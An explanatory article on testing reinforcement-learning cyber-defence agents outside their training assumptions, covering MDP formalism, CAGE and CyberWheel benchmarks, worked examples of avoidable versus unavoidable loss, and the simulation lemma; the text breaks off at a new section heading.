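# Testing learned defenders outside their training model: how attackers exploit the assumptions of a Markov decision process

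## Learned defenders and the model behind their test scores

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to respond to network intrusions without waiting for a human operator. Security teams already automate part of this work with playbooks, which are fixed rules for isolating or reinstalling a machine when a known warning sign appears. Over the past five years or so, researchers have tried to replace these rules with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Such a program can't practise on live intrusions in a working network, so it practises in a simulator against a simulated attacker, and it is usually tested there too. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, an audit of one widely used simulator, know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way. The evidence for learned defence is therefore mostly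 simulator scores, and interpreting them requires some knowledge of what the simulator contains.

### A defender as a Markov decision process

Suppose a small company network has a dozen machines. An attacker controls one staff computer and wants to reach the server that runs the factory. At each time step, the defender can monitor the whole network for suspicious activity, analyse a single machine in detail, remove malicious software from a machine, restore a machine from a clean copy, or place a decoy, which is a fake service that wastes the attacker's time. It can take only one of these actions per step. Restoring is the surest action but also the most disruptive, because people can't use the machine while it is being restored.

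The usual mathematical form for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in security, define it by five parts:

- S, the set of states. Here a state records, for every machine, whether the attacker has found it, scanned it, gained ordinary user access, or gained root access, meaning full control.
- A, the set of actions, which is the list above with a target machine attached where one is needed.
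- T(s' | s, a), the transition function, which gives the probability that the network is in state s' at the next step if it is in state s now and the defender does a. If the attacker has user access to a server and the defender only monitors, the attacker may well have root access one step later.
- R, the reward, a number the defender receives at each step. In network defence it is mostly a penalty.
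- γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For the defenders discussed here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it to raise the expected discounted return:

G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

The discount factor can determine what the defender learns to do. Suppose a restore loses 1 point now and prevents an attack that would lose 10 points thirty steps later. With γ = 0.99, the future loss counts as 10 × 0.99³⁰, or about 7.4 points, so the better policy is to restore. With γ = 0.9, it counts as about 0.4 points, and the better policy is not to restore.

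"Markov" means that, under T, the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the network got there. A defender rarely sees enough of the network to treat its own view as such a state. McFadden and colleagues mention stolen credentials and established footholds, which affect what an attacker can do next but are not visible to the defender. The standard solution is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds a set of observations Ω and a rule O(o | s, a) for the probability of each observation. The defender then acts on an incomplete set of alerts, some of them false, and must remember earlier alerts to infer what it cannot see.

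### The attacker inside the transition function

The five parts don't include the attacker, although the attacker's moves change the state. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual framing, in which the environment is everything except the defender: the machines, the ordinary users and the attacker. Everything later in this subject depends on treating the attacker as part of the environment.

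Start with a model that has both players in it, T(s' | s, a, b), where b is the attacker's action. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe their own simulator in this way, with transitions that depend on the joint action of all the agents. Now fix the attacker's code c, which picks action b in state s with probability c(b | s), and average over its choices:

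T(s' | s, a, c) = Σ_b c(b | s) · T(s' | s, a, b)

The attacker's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so this is an ordinary one-player problem in which c is a constant, and any standard learning algorithm will run on it. If the code keeps a record of anything, such as its progress through a plan, that record has to be part of s, or the Markov condition fails. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) includes c in its notation, while the textbook form T(s' | s, a) omits it.

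A fixed attacker is thus a modelling assumption, like the number of machines or the reliability of the alarms. The learning algorithm receives only outcomes drawn from the left-hand side of that equation, so it cannot separate facts about networks, such as that a break-in needs a reachable service, from the habits of one particular attack program. A policy that exploits either will score better. Kiely and colleagues found that one of the defenders they studied exploited the attacker's habits. It relied heavily on a single type of decoy against an attacker that persistently retries a set plan, but against a more exploratory attacker it used many types of decoy and restored machines more often. Both strategies are sensible responses to the attacker in question, but they provide little evidence of how the defender would fare against somebody who notices the decoys.

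### The standard testbeds

Most published scores come from a few simulators. The best-known scores come from CybORG, the simulator used in the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation). TTCP, a defence-research partnership of five governments, runs these public competitions.

CAGE Challenge 2, released in 2022, is close to the example above. Its network has 13 hosts in three subnets: five user machines, an enterprise subnet with three servers and the defender's own host, and an operational subnet with three hosts and the operational server. The attacker starts with root access to one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from that machine. To advance, the attacker must discover the machines on a subnet, discover the services on one of them, exploit a service, escalate to root access, and carry out an "Impact" action on the operational server. Monitoring detects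 95% of exploits, according to *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026). The defender's Remove action works only until the attacker has root access, and after that only Restore works. At each step, the defender chooses one of 145 actions based on an observation of the network. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) gives the size of this observation as 52 bits, four for each host.

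CAGE 2 comes with three scripted attackers, programs that follow hand-written rules and do not adapt to the defender:

- B-line starts with some knowledge of the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the operational server.
- Meander starts with none, and tries to gain privileged access to every machine in a subnet before it moves to the next.
- Sleep does nothing. It tests whether the defender can leave a quiet network alone.

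MiniCAGE is a fast rewrite of the same scenario. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) report that it runs up to about a thousand times faster than the original when many copies run in parallel, which makes it practical to train attackers as well as defenders. They ran three simple defenders against B-line and Meander in both versions, and the rewards matched almost perfectly. They also found bugs in the original, including that only some kinds of exploit reliably triggered the penalty and that on certain hosts the defender's observations often didn't show a break-in. A defender trained on the original was trained with those bugs, regardless of how the documentation described the scenario.

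CAGE Challenge 4, from 2024, is larger and more complicated. It has five defenders, each responsible for its own part of the network, and an episode lasts 500 steps. The number of machines varies randomly between episodes. Simulated users set off false alarms as they work and sometimes let an attacker in by opening a phishing email, so there can be several attackers at once, up to one per security zone. A Restore action occupies a defender for five steps and a Remove for three. The official evaluation uses a single attacker program, FiniteStateRedAgent, which picks a host at random and then draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities that depends on how far it has got with that host.

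*Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues, 2024) describes CyberWheel, an environment from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which users set the network, actions and rewards through configuration files. The defender mainly places decoys, though it can also isolate and restore hosts. Its observations pass through simulated detectors that can lose alerts, add noise or raise false alerts. The default attacker follows a scripted sequence from a ping sweep to an attack on a server. Because so much is adjustable, a CyberWheel test result is hard to interpret without knowing the configuration. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), for example, used a network of five hosts.

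### How the scores work

In CAGE 2 the defender can only lose points. Kiely and colleagues give the reward at each step as

R = −0.1 (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

where "hosts" and "servers" count the machines on which the attacker has root access, and "restore" and "impact" are 1 if that action took place on this step and 0 otherwise. The "− 1" excuses the machine the attacker holds from the start. If the attacker has root access to that machine, two more user machines and one server, and the defender restores something, the step costs 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points. The best possible total is zero. The organisers ran every entry for 1,000 episodes at each of three lengths, 30, 50 and 100 steps. Over 100 steps against B-line the strongest entry lost between 11 and 12 points, a little more than the price of one successful Impact.

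CAGE 4 also starts at zero and subtracts points, mostly when simulated users cannot work or cannot reach a service, and when the attacker completes an Impact. The numbers are much larger. Rice and colleagues put the score for doing nothing at −6,593, and that of KEEP, a leading defender built on a graph neural network, at about −191. They also found that every Restore subtracts one point, a penalty that is missing from the reward tables in the official instructions and makes up 41% of KEEP's loss. KEEP picks its actions partly at random, so its average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the gap of less than 5 points between the top two leaderboard entries.

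CyberWheel scores can be positive. In tests by Masukawa and colleagues, its defender earned about 4,575 points against the default attacker. That score cannot sensibly be compared with one from CAGE, and equal percentage drops in the two are not equivalent.

### Three claims that a good score might support

People say that a defender is "robust" when they mean quite different things. Write V(π, c, M) for the expected score of policy π against attacker c under rules M. The rules cover everything in the model except the attacker's choices: the network, the actions open to each side, the timing, the observations and the reward. Suppose training used attacker c₀ and rules M₀. Then the three claims are:

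1. *Training attackers.* The defender does well against the attackers it trained on. V(π, c₀, M₀) is high.
2. *Any attacker, same rules.* The defender does well against every attacker that keeps to the simulator's rules. The minimum of V(π, c, M₀) over all permitted c is high.
3. *Changed rules.* The defender does well when the rules themselves differ from those in training. V(π, c, M) is high for some stated range of M beyond M₀.

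An ordinary benchmark run, with new random seeds and the same scripted attackers, supports only the claim about training attackers. The CAGE 2 results show how closely a design can fit that test. The entries that generally did best contained several policies, each trained against a different scripted attacker, and a selector that identified the attacker and handed control to the matching policy. These entries had no matching policy for an attacker other than B-line or Meander, and the competition didn't include one. An entry's results could also differ widely between those two attackers. Over 100 steps, one entry lost about 17 points against B-line and 58 against Meander, while another lost about 54 against B-line and 29 against Meander.

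To test a defender against other attackers under the same rules, the tester has to keep the simulator fixed and change how the attacker chooses its actions. This is an in-model test. Rice and colleagues did this by hand in CAGE 4, without searching for weaknesses in either of the defenders they tested, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Their attacker, Wrecker, has the same actions as the standard one. On a host it fully controls, in a subnet it has yet to explore, the standard attacker chooses to look for more machines half the time. Wrecker chooses this 5% of the time and nearly always chooses to do damage otherwise. It also prefers to return to machines it already holds. Against Wrecker, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and H-MARL Expert's fell from −136 to −843.

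Wrecker was not the worst case. Masukawa and colleagues trained a language model to write attack programs and drove a retrained copy of KEEP down to about −2,084, though in a slightly different set-up. One damaging attacker is enough to refute the same-rules claim, but an attacker that fails to do damage supports it only as far as one believes that the search for attackers was thorough.

Finding out how a defender handles changed rules requires an out-of-model test, in which the tester alters the simulator itself. For example, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities* takes defenders trained in the original CAGE 2, moves them to an extended version where the attacker has new actions, and trains attackers to use those actions. Strong results under the old rules, even against a perfect attacker, would not predict the outcome, because the new actions were not available to that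 attacker. Likewise, a defender's success on a new network against the same scripted attacker does not show that it can cope with a cleverer attacker on the old network.

Whether a test falls outside a defender's training model depends on the simulator. A different number of machines is a changed rule for a defender trained in CAGE 2, but normal for one trained in CAGE 4. The same is true of several attackers acting at once. Reports of out-of-model results therefore need to specify the training model. This can be difficult, because McFadden and colleagues found that more than half of the 66 papers they reviewed leave part of the MDP unclear.

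A few months before the first CAGE challenge opened, *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) argued that network defence is a collection of games with uncertain and possibly changing rules, rather than one game with a fixed rulebook like chess. In the paper's experiment, a defender on a ten-machine network faced an attacker trying to steal data. The defender did much worse when the attacker mixed in actions that looked like those of ordinary users. In the plotted run, the defender was learning against this deceptive attacker and still found no suitable policy, so the run is not a clean test of how a trained defender handles an unexpected attacker. The paper proposed defining the task as a distribution of network environments, so that testers could identify where a policy stops working.

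## A worked example: two defenders with the same score, one of which is overwhelmed

A network of four machines is small enough to show by hand how two defenders can earn the same perfect score and then fare very differently when the attacker changes. The network has one critical server and three workstations. Each step has three parts:

1. The attacker strikes. Every strike succeeds and sets off an alarm on that machine, and the alarm sounds until the defender restores the machine.
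2. The defender may restore one machine, which is then clean at once.
3. The defender pays for whatever is still compromised: 10 points for the server and 1 point for each workstation.

There are no false alarms and no hidden break-ins, so the defender sees the whole state. Restoring is free, unlike in CAGE.

In the training model, the attacker attacks one machine per step. Policy A restores alarmed workstations before the server, while Policy B restores the server first. Two alarms never sound at once, so both policies always restore the one alarmed machine and get a perfect score of 0. More test episodes or new random seeds would not reveal a difference between them.

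### Two strikes per step

The attacker now strikes the server and one clean workstation on each of 100 steps. If no workstation is clean, it strikes only the server. This is an out-of-model test because the training rules allowed only one strike per step.

Under policy A, the first step leaves the server and one workstation compromised. A restores the workstation and loses 10 points for the server. The same thing happens on every later step, because there is always a new workstation alarm to handle first. A never restores the server and loses 10 × 100 = 1,000 points.

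Policy B restores the server every time and falls behind on the workstations. It ends the first step with one workstation compromised, the second with two, and the third and every later step with all three, so it loses 1 + 2 + 3 × 98 = 297 points.

No policy with one restoration per step can keep the penalty below 297 points against this attacker, even if its designer knew the attack in advance. If all three workstations ended every step compromised, the penalty would be 300 points. Each time a workstation ends a step clean, the penalty falls by 1 point. All three workstations start clean. Two are still clean after the first step and one after the second, and these lower the penalty by 3 points in total, to 297.

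To take off more, the defender has to restore a workstation, and then the server stays compromised for that step and costs 10. The restored workstation doesn't stay clean for long. Only the number of clean workstations affects the cost, so suppose the attacker always picks the one that has been clean longest. There are never more than three clean ones and the attacker takes one per step, so a restored workstation ends at most three steps clean. Each such restoration therefore costs 10 points and saves at most 3. A policy that restores workstations k times loses at least 297 + 7k points, which is smallest when k = 0. (Doing nothing on a step is worse still, since it costs the same 10 points and saves none.)

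### Unavoidable and avoidable loss

A lost 1,000 points. With the same actions and alarms, the best policy for the changed environment would still have lost 297 of them, so those were unavoidable and the other 703 were avoidable.

The split works for any defender and any change of rules. Using V(π, c, M) as before, with c₀ and M₀ for training, write V*(c, M) for the best score that any policy could get with the same actions and information. Then

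drop in score = [V(π, c₀, M₀) − V*(c, M)] + [V*(c, M) − V(π, c, M)]

The first bracket is the unavoidable loss and the second is the avoidable loss. For A, the unavoidable loss is 0 + 297 = 297 and the avoidable loss is −297 + 1,000 = 703. The unavoidable loss can be negative if the changed environment is easier than the training model.

The second bracket is, or is very close to, what reinforcement-learning theory calls regret. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a policy's regret as the gap between its expected return and that of an optimal policy with access to the true MDP. (Choosing a policy to minimise its largest regret over a class of models is one form of worst-case planning.) When some break-ins are hidden, though, a policy with access to everything is too strict a standard, because it could act on facts the defender never got from any alert. The regret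 would then overstate the avoidable loss.

A tester can't work out V* by hand in a full simulator, but can train a second defender in the changed environment and use its score as a stand-in. The true V* is at least that high, so the gap between the two defenders' scores is a lower limit on the avoidable loss, and the rest of the drop in score is an upper limit on the unavoidable loss.

An experiment by McFadden and colleagues in MiniCAGE can be read this way. They trained one defender in a simulator where the defender moves first, and another where the attacker moves first. In their own settings the two performed about equally well, scoring −17.2 and −15.8 respectively, and these scores didn't show which would do worse when the researchers swapped the order of moves. After the swap, the defender trained to move first fell to −72.7, a drop of 55.5 points. The entire drop was avoidable, because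 the other defender had scored −15.8 under the same rules. That other defender dropped only 5.2 points after the swap, to −21.0, and at least 3.8 of those points were avoidable.

The same arithmetic applies when the attacker gains new actions. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* reports that a frozen defender scored −894.1 against an attacker with new flooding and stealth actions, while a retrained one scored −39.7, so most of the frozen defender's loss was avoidable.

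Running both defenders through the same attacks also makes the comparison more precise. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains motion-planning programs against simulated adversaries, scores each planner by how far it falls short of a reference planner in the same scene under the same attack. Some scenes are hard for any planner, and subtracting the reference score removes much of that difficulty. The variance of the difference is

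Var(planner) + Var(reference) − 2 Cov(planner, reference)

This is smaller than the variance of the planner's own score when the covariance is more than half the variance of the reference score, so the two scores have to rise and fall together. A tester can encourage that by using the same random seeds for both.

### A bad policy or too little capacity

Flooding, in which the attacker strikes more machines than the defender can repair, overwhelms policy A. To test how far limited capacity explains this, we can give the defender two restorations per step. A then restores the workstation followed by the server, B restores them in the opposite order, and neither loses a point.

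A third policy, C, restores a machine when exactly one alarm is sounding and does nothing when there are more. It also has a perfect training score. Under two strikes per step, it loses everything that either A or B loses, and a second restoration doesn't help because C never uses the first.

| Points lost over 100 steps | One strike, one restoration | Two strikes, one restoration | Two strikes, two restorations |
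|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (workstations first) | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Policy B (server first) | 0 | 297 | 0 |
| Policy C (nothing if several alarms sound) | 0 | 1,297 | 1,297 |
| Best possible | 0 | 297 | 0 |

B collapses only because its capacity is limited, while C's collapse with two restorations is due entirely to its policy. A's collapse has both causes, but a tester who only tried adding capacity would blame the shortage alone, because a second restoration removes all 1,000 points of A's loss. A different order of priority would have saved 703 of those points without the added capacity. The test for a shortage is therefore how well the best available policy performs with the original capacity.

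The choice of attack also matters. Suppose the attacker ignores the server and strikes two clean workstations per step, or one if only one is left. A and B then behave identically. Each ends the first step with one workstation compromised and every later step with two, for an unavoidable loss of 1 + 2 × 99 = 199 points. A tester who ran only this attack would correctly find that both defenders lack capacity but would miss the fault in A.

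In CAGE 4, time limits a defender's capacity because each Restore occupies it for five steps. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator discards any order sent to a busy defender without giving an error message, and still applies the one-point penalty for a discarded Restore. The documented observation doesn't show whether a defender is busy, but KEEP and H-MARL Expert get this information through their own code. When the researchers switched off H-MARL Expert's check, the simulator carried out the same actions, but the defender lost another 146 points per episode, all from penalties for discarded Restores.

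Bad timing can also waste capacity the defender has. The same researchers added a scripted supervisor that sometimes overrides KEEP's choices, and compared sending the supervisor's orders immediately with holding them until the defender was free. Holding them gained 25.3 points per episode against the standard attacker and 172.7 against Wrecker, and the penalty accounted for only a small part of the 172.7. When discarded orders leave machines compromised, the defender would appear to somebody watching the network to be short of capacity, especially under heavier attack.

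### States that training never visits

Policies A, B and C differ only in situations that never came up in training. At each decision, each of the four machines is either clean or compromised, which makes 16 possible states. Training reaches only the four with a single compromised machine. In each of the other 12, the defender could restore any one of the four machines or do nothing without changing its training score. So 5¹², or about 244 million, fixed rules have a perfect score. Nothing in the training score favors B over A. If the defender is a neural network, its choices in those 12 states are a by-product of what it learned in the other four.

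In theory, policies with the same score can still act differently. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) separates an optimal policy, which gets the best possible return from the given starting conditions, from a uniformly optimal one, which does so from every state. An optimal policy may do anything in states it never reaches. In one example, there are two routes to a goal, and one policy always goes left while the other always goes right. Each would make the wrong move on the other's route but never goes there, so both always reach the goal. A policy that chooses between them by coin toss at every state ends up in a bad state half the time. Mixing two optimal policies can therefore produce a poor one, which is some reason for caution about defenders that switch between several trained policies mid-episode.

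More training on the same task doesn't help. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even with unlimited data and computation, an agent would learn only how to solve its training task. Charniak (2020), in *Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes*, recounts earlier work on a game in which no action adds or removes enemies, so a state with a different number of enemies can't occur in training. When the researchers put a trained agent in such a state, it could behave roughly like policy C, failing to leave its starting position because it kept trying to walk into a neighbouring wall.

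Some learned controllers do carry over to new states, and a partial theory explains when. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) studies a much simpler setting, in which a controller must steer a linear system back to zero. It proves that a controller trained by policy gradient, a standard method of improving a policy step by step, doesn't extrapolate to unseen starting states without enough exploration in training. How far it extrapolates depends on how widely the system moves from the starting states used in training. The four-machine network hardly moves, because a correct restoration returns every machine to clean after each strike. A defender that does well in training may therefore get little experience of trouble.

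An obvious remedy is to start some training episodes with several machines already compromised. Suppose the attacker still strikes one machine per step, chosen at random. The order in which the defender restores machines doesn't affect how many are compromised later, so the defender does best to leave workstations waiting and never the server. Training would now penalise A and favour B, even though nobody had thought of an attacker with two strikes. Experiments in *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, support the general idea. Restarting the agent from many different states improved its policy over a larger part of the state space than training from the usual start, but none of the methods tried came close to the optimal values across all states.

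Varied starts are also limited in principle, because they teach the defender what to do in a state assuming the training rules continue to hold. In the four-machine network, handling the server first happens to be right for both one strike and two. But if a rule change also changes the best response, a policy that is optimal from every state in the training model can still be wrong.

### How far a small error in the model can move a score

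The attack on A and B changes the rules on every step. A simulator may instead be only slightly wrong, and then there is a general limit on how far a policy's value can move, known as the simulation lemma. Take two models with the same states and actions and run the same policy in both. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R_max. (Penalties fit this form after adding a constant: in the four-machine network the reward would be 13 minus the cost.) Let ε_R be the largest difference between the two models' expected rewards in any state. Let ε_P be the largest total variation distance between their next-state probabilities, meaning the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Then the policy's value differs between the models by at most

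ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max / (1 − γ)²

The derivation is short. Write V and V̂ for the policy's values in the two models, R and R̂ for its expected rewards, and P and P̂ for its next-state probabilities. The value of a state is its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s'|s) − P̂(s'|s)] V(s') + γ Σ P̂(s'|s) [V(s') − V̂(s')]

where the sums run over next states s'. Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state.

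- The first term is at most ε_R.
- In the second, V always lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so moving a share ε_P of the probability from the worst state to the best changes the average by at most ε_P R_max/(1 − γ).
- The third is γ times an average of gaps, none of them larger than D.

So D ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P R_max/(1 − γ) + γD. Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the bound.

Transition errors can change the value far more than reward errors can. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the transition term in the error bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) (roughly the number of future steps that count). If γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the highest possible value is 100. A reward error of 0.01 can change the value by at most 1, while for a transition error of 0.01 the bound allows a change of 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99. According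 to the survey, this kind of compounding is why some methods that learn inside a fitted model run it for fewer than about ten steps at a time; CAGE episodes are far longer.

The figure of 99 is too pessimistic. The derivation lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability on every step without limit, which soon adds up to more than all of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two models' predictions still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_P)ᵗ. For R_max = 1 this leads to the bound

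1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P))

which no one can improve, because they also give a case that reaches it. A system earns 1 point per step forever in the first model. In the second, it has a 1% chance per step of failing permanently and earning nothing from then on. Its value is 100 in the first model and 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50, in the second. An error that would be very hard to notice in a simulator's output on any one step has halved the value.

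The possible loss also grows with the length of the test. For episodes of fixed length with no discounting, Lobel and Parr's version of the bound allows a 1% transition error to remove about 37 of 100 possible points over 100 steps, and about 401 of 500 over 500 steps. They also show that a policy that is optimal in the wrong model falls short of the best policy for the right one by at most twice the bound. This limits the avoidable loss, but with γ = 0.99 and a 1% error the limit is 99.5 points out of 100, which rules out almost nothing.

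With two certain strikes per step instead of one, ε_P is 1 and the bound allows any result. The bound is also the same for every policy, so it cannot distinguish A from B even when the change is small. Suppose the attacker strikes one clean workstation per step, as it might in training, and has a 1% chance on each step of also striking the server. The first time it strikes both, A restores the workstation. Each later step brings another workstation to restore, so the server stays compromised until the end of the episode. Over 100 steps, A loses about 372 points on average. B restores the server at once, falls one workstation behind, and loses about 48.

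## Listing the model's assumptions and changing them one at a time

An experiment can show which of a model's assumptions a particular defender depends on, which the simulation lemma can't do. The tester first lists the assumptions, then freezes the defender, changes one assumption in the simulator, and compares the defender's score with that of a second defender trained under the change.

### Writing the list

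Published descriptions of a simulator are not a safe source for this list because they can conflict. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) gives attacker-first as the standard order of moves in CAGE 2. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), which logged the original simulator step by step, describes the defender as moving first. McFadden and colleagues treat defender-first as the original order in their MiniCAGE experiments, but their appendix puts the attacker first. Bates and colleagues also give MiniCAGE 52-bit observations and 145 actions, while McFadden and colleagues give it 78-number observations and 53 actions. These may be different versions or settings of the software rather than mistakes. Either way, the tester has to take each entry from the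 code the defender ran on and check it against a logged episode.

The table covers each part of a simulator like CAGE 2. The last column gives the smallest change that would expose a defender's dependence on each assumption. The numbers in that column are only examples.

| Part of the model | Typical assumption | How an attacker could break it | Smallest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | A restored machine is as safe as one the attacker never reached | Keep a stolen password and log back in | Let the attacker regain access one step after a Restore, with a set probability |
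| Observations | Monitoring catches 95% of exploits | Use a quieter exploit | Lower the detection rate to 80% |
| Defender actions | A Restore takes one step | Strike again while the defender is busy | Make a Restore take three steps |
| Attacker actions | The attacker has only the moves on the simulator's list | Use a technique that isn't on the list | Add one move |
| Timing and turn order | Each side moves once per step, in a fixed order | Move twice before the defender responds | Reverse the order, then randomise it |
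| Simultaneous attackers | One attacker works on one machine at a time | Strike several machines at once | Run two copies of the same scripted attacker |
| Benign users | False alarms come at a fixed rate, whatever the attacker does | Act when ordinary traffic is heaviest | Double the false-alarm rate |
| Network layout | The machines, their software and the routes between them never change | Find a route the designers missed | Shuffle the order of the hosts, or add one route |
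| Reward | User-level access to a machine costs nothing | Do harm without ever taking full control | Rescore the old logs, counting every machine with any attacker access |
| Episode length | The attack starts at once and is over by step 100 | Wait before acting | Run 200 steps, with an attacker that does nothing for the first 100 |

The tests differ a lot in how much work they take. Rescoring the logs requires no new episodes. Adding an attacker move takes the most work because a scripted attacker would never use the new move, so someone has to write or train an attacker that does.

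The entries in the third column should be things a real attacker might do. Molina-Markham and colleagues warn that allowing an arbitrary range of attacker behaviour would make it impossible to learn or evaluate a policy. Some of a model's assumptions put the defender at a disadvantage. Claypoole and colleagues point out that CAGE 2 gives the defender no way to block an attacker's traffic, a common response in practice that CAGE 4 includes.

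### Choosing what to test first

A tester with little time could start with the faults that researchers most often leave in their models. To measure how common these are, McFadden and colleagues collected 1,603 papers on deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity and kept the 363 that appeared in a leading venue or drew more than ten citations a year. Screening for topic, language and length left 66. Two reviewers independently marked each of 11 faults as present, partly present or absent in every paper. They agreed on 81.5% of the marks, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.71. They settled the disagreements by discussion and chose the milder mark when the evidence was ambiguous.

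Every paper had at least two faults, and the average was 5.8. That average counts a partial fault as a whole one. Adding up the published shares gives about 3.0 full faults and 2.8 partial ones per paper, which is still a lot for work selected for its standing in the field. Four of the faults concern the match between the model and the real task:

| Fault | Present | Partly present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
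| Partial observability: the defender lacks information, and the design does nothing to compensate | 30.3% | 30.3% | 60.6% |
| Non-stationarity: the real task changes over time, and the model doesn't | 34.9% | 19.7% | 54.6% |
| Modelling correctness: the model breaks the Markov condition or misstates the task | 25.8% | 9.1% | 34.9% |
| Underlying assumptions: training or use needs something unavailable in practice | 15.2% | 13.6% | 28.8% |

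The most common kind of unhandled change was in the behaviour of other actors, such as an attacker whose actions the model treats as fixed. This suggests starting with the rows for observations and the attacker. The shares are only a rough guide for network defence, because only seven of the 66 papers are about it and the review excluded systems with several learning agents. The other papers cover subjects such as malware and intrusion detection.

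Hicks and colleagues base their advice on network defence on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments, so it is expert opinion rather than experimental evidence. The participants repeatedly raised the problem of "magic" observations, which are facts that a simulator can supply but no monitoring tool could, such as a flag for whether a machine is compromised. A tester should look for these early, because a defender that relies on one would lose it on a real network, however well it did in the other tests. Hicks and colleagues also consider the one-move-each structure unrealistic, since real scans, repairs and attacks take different lengths of time and overlap. They recommend that anyone who keeps this structure measure how sensitive the trained defender is to it. Fixed-length episodes also need a justification, because they bias a defender towards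 short-term gains, while some intruders hold access for months or years before they act.

A particular defender's own logs are a better guide to it than any survey. Claypoole and colleagues examined Cardiffuni and Mindrake, which came first and third in CAGE 2. They ran the standard evaluation of 9,000 episodes and recorded the true condition of every machine before each of the defender's moves. About 56% of Cardiffuni's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% were Removes on a machine where the attacker had user-level access, so only about one Remove in 200 could have had any effect.

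This habit does no harm in CAGE 2, where an unnecessary Remove carries no penalty and takes only one step. In CAGE 4 a Remove takes three steps, so a defender with the same habit would usually be busy when an attack came. The first test for Cardiffuni should therefore be a longer Remove. Mindrake relies more on decoys. Across both entries, decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access directly, so a natural first test for Mindrake is an attacker that can recognise decoys, as CAGE 4's attackers can.

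The same logs also contain faults that can be found without changing the rules. Between 65% and 70% of Restores went to machines where the attacker had only user-level access, and Remove, which carries no penalty, would have worked just as well. About 40–45% of the scripted attackers' attempts to gain root access were on machines where they already had it. They also tended to repeat an attack that had just failed, so a more careful attacker could do better under the same rules.

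### Reversing the order of moves

The MiniCAGE experiment on turn order, used earlier to illustrate avoidable loss, is a good example to follow for this kind of test. When the attacker moved first, the defender trained to move first scored 56.9 points worse than the one trained to move second, and all of this gap was avoidable loss.

McFadden and colleagues also trained a third defender on a mixture of the two orders:

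| Trained on | Attacker first | Defender first | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | −15.8 | −21.0 | −18.3 |
| Defender first | −72.7 | −17.2 | −45.5 |
| Mixed order | −28.4 | −19.9 | −24.6 |

In the test with mixed move order, the defender trained only with the attacker going first scored −18.3, better than the −24.6 scored by the defender trained on the mixed order. The 95% confidence intervals for these two scores don't overlap. The experiment doesn't explain the difference, but it shows that varying an assumption during training doesn't guarantee a good result when that assumption varies in the test.

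The order of moves can also change what the score counts. Bates and colleagues illustrate this with Yawning Titan, a more abstract simulator in which the attacker spreads through a graph of machines. In their example, the attacker's move brings the number of compromised machines to three, and the defender then repairs one. The simulator calculates the reward at the end of the step, so it counts two. If the attacker moved last instead, the reward would count its latest success. The researchers therefore use a "ground truth" score, the larger of the mid-step and end-of-step counts:

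Score(t) = max(m_mid, m_end)

Here it equals 3. If a tester reverses the order without a score of this kind, part of the measured change may come from the reward counting different moments. Comparing two defenders under the same order, as in the 56.9-point gap, removes most of the problem because the reward counts the same moments for both.

The experiments also included a random order, which alternated attacker-first and defender-first steps, so the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row. But each defender faced the same order in testing as in training. The results therefore show how well a defender can do under an order it was prepared for, not under an unexpected one.

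The ground-truth score is also useful for the reward row of the list because it doesn't depend on the training reward. Bates and colleagues trained Yawning Titan defenders on five different rewards. The best reward, on average, was one point when no machine was compromised, minus one when all were, and otherwise zero. Defenders trained on this simple reward lost fewer machines than those trained on the detailed penalties that most such simulators use. A tester can't change the reward a frozen defender was trained on, but can use the ground-truth score to check whether a high reward goes with a well-defended network.

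### Changing the attacker

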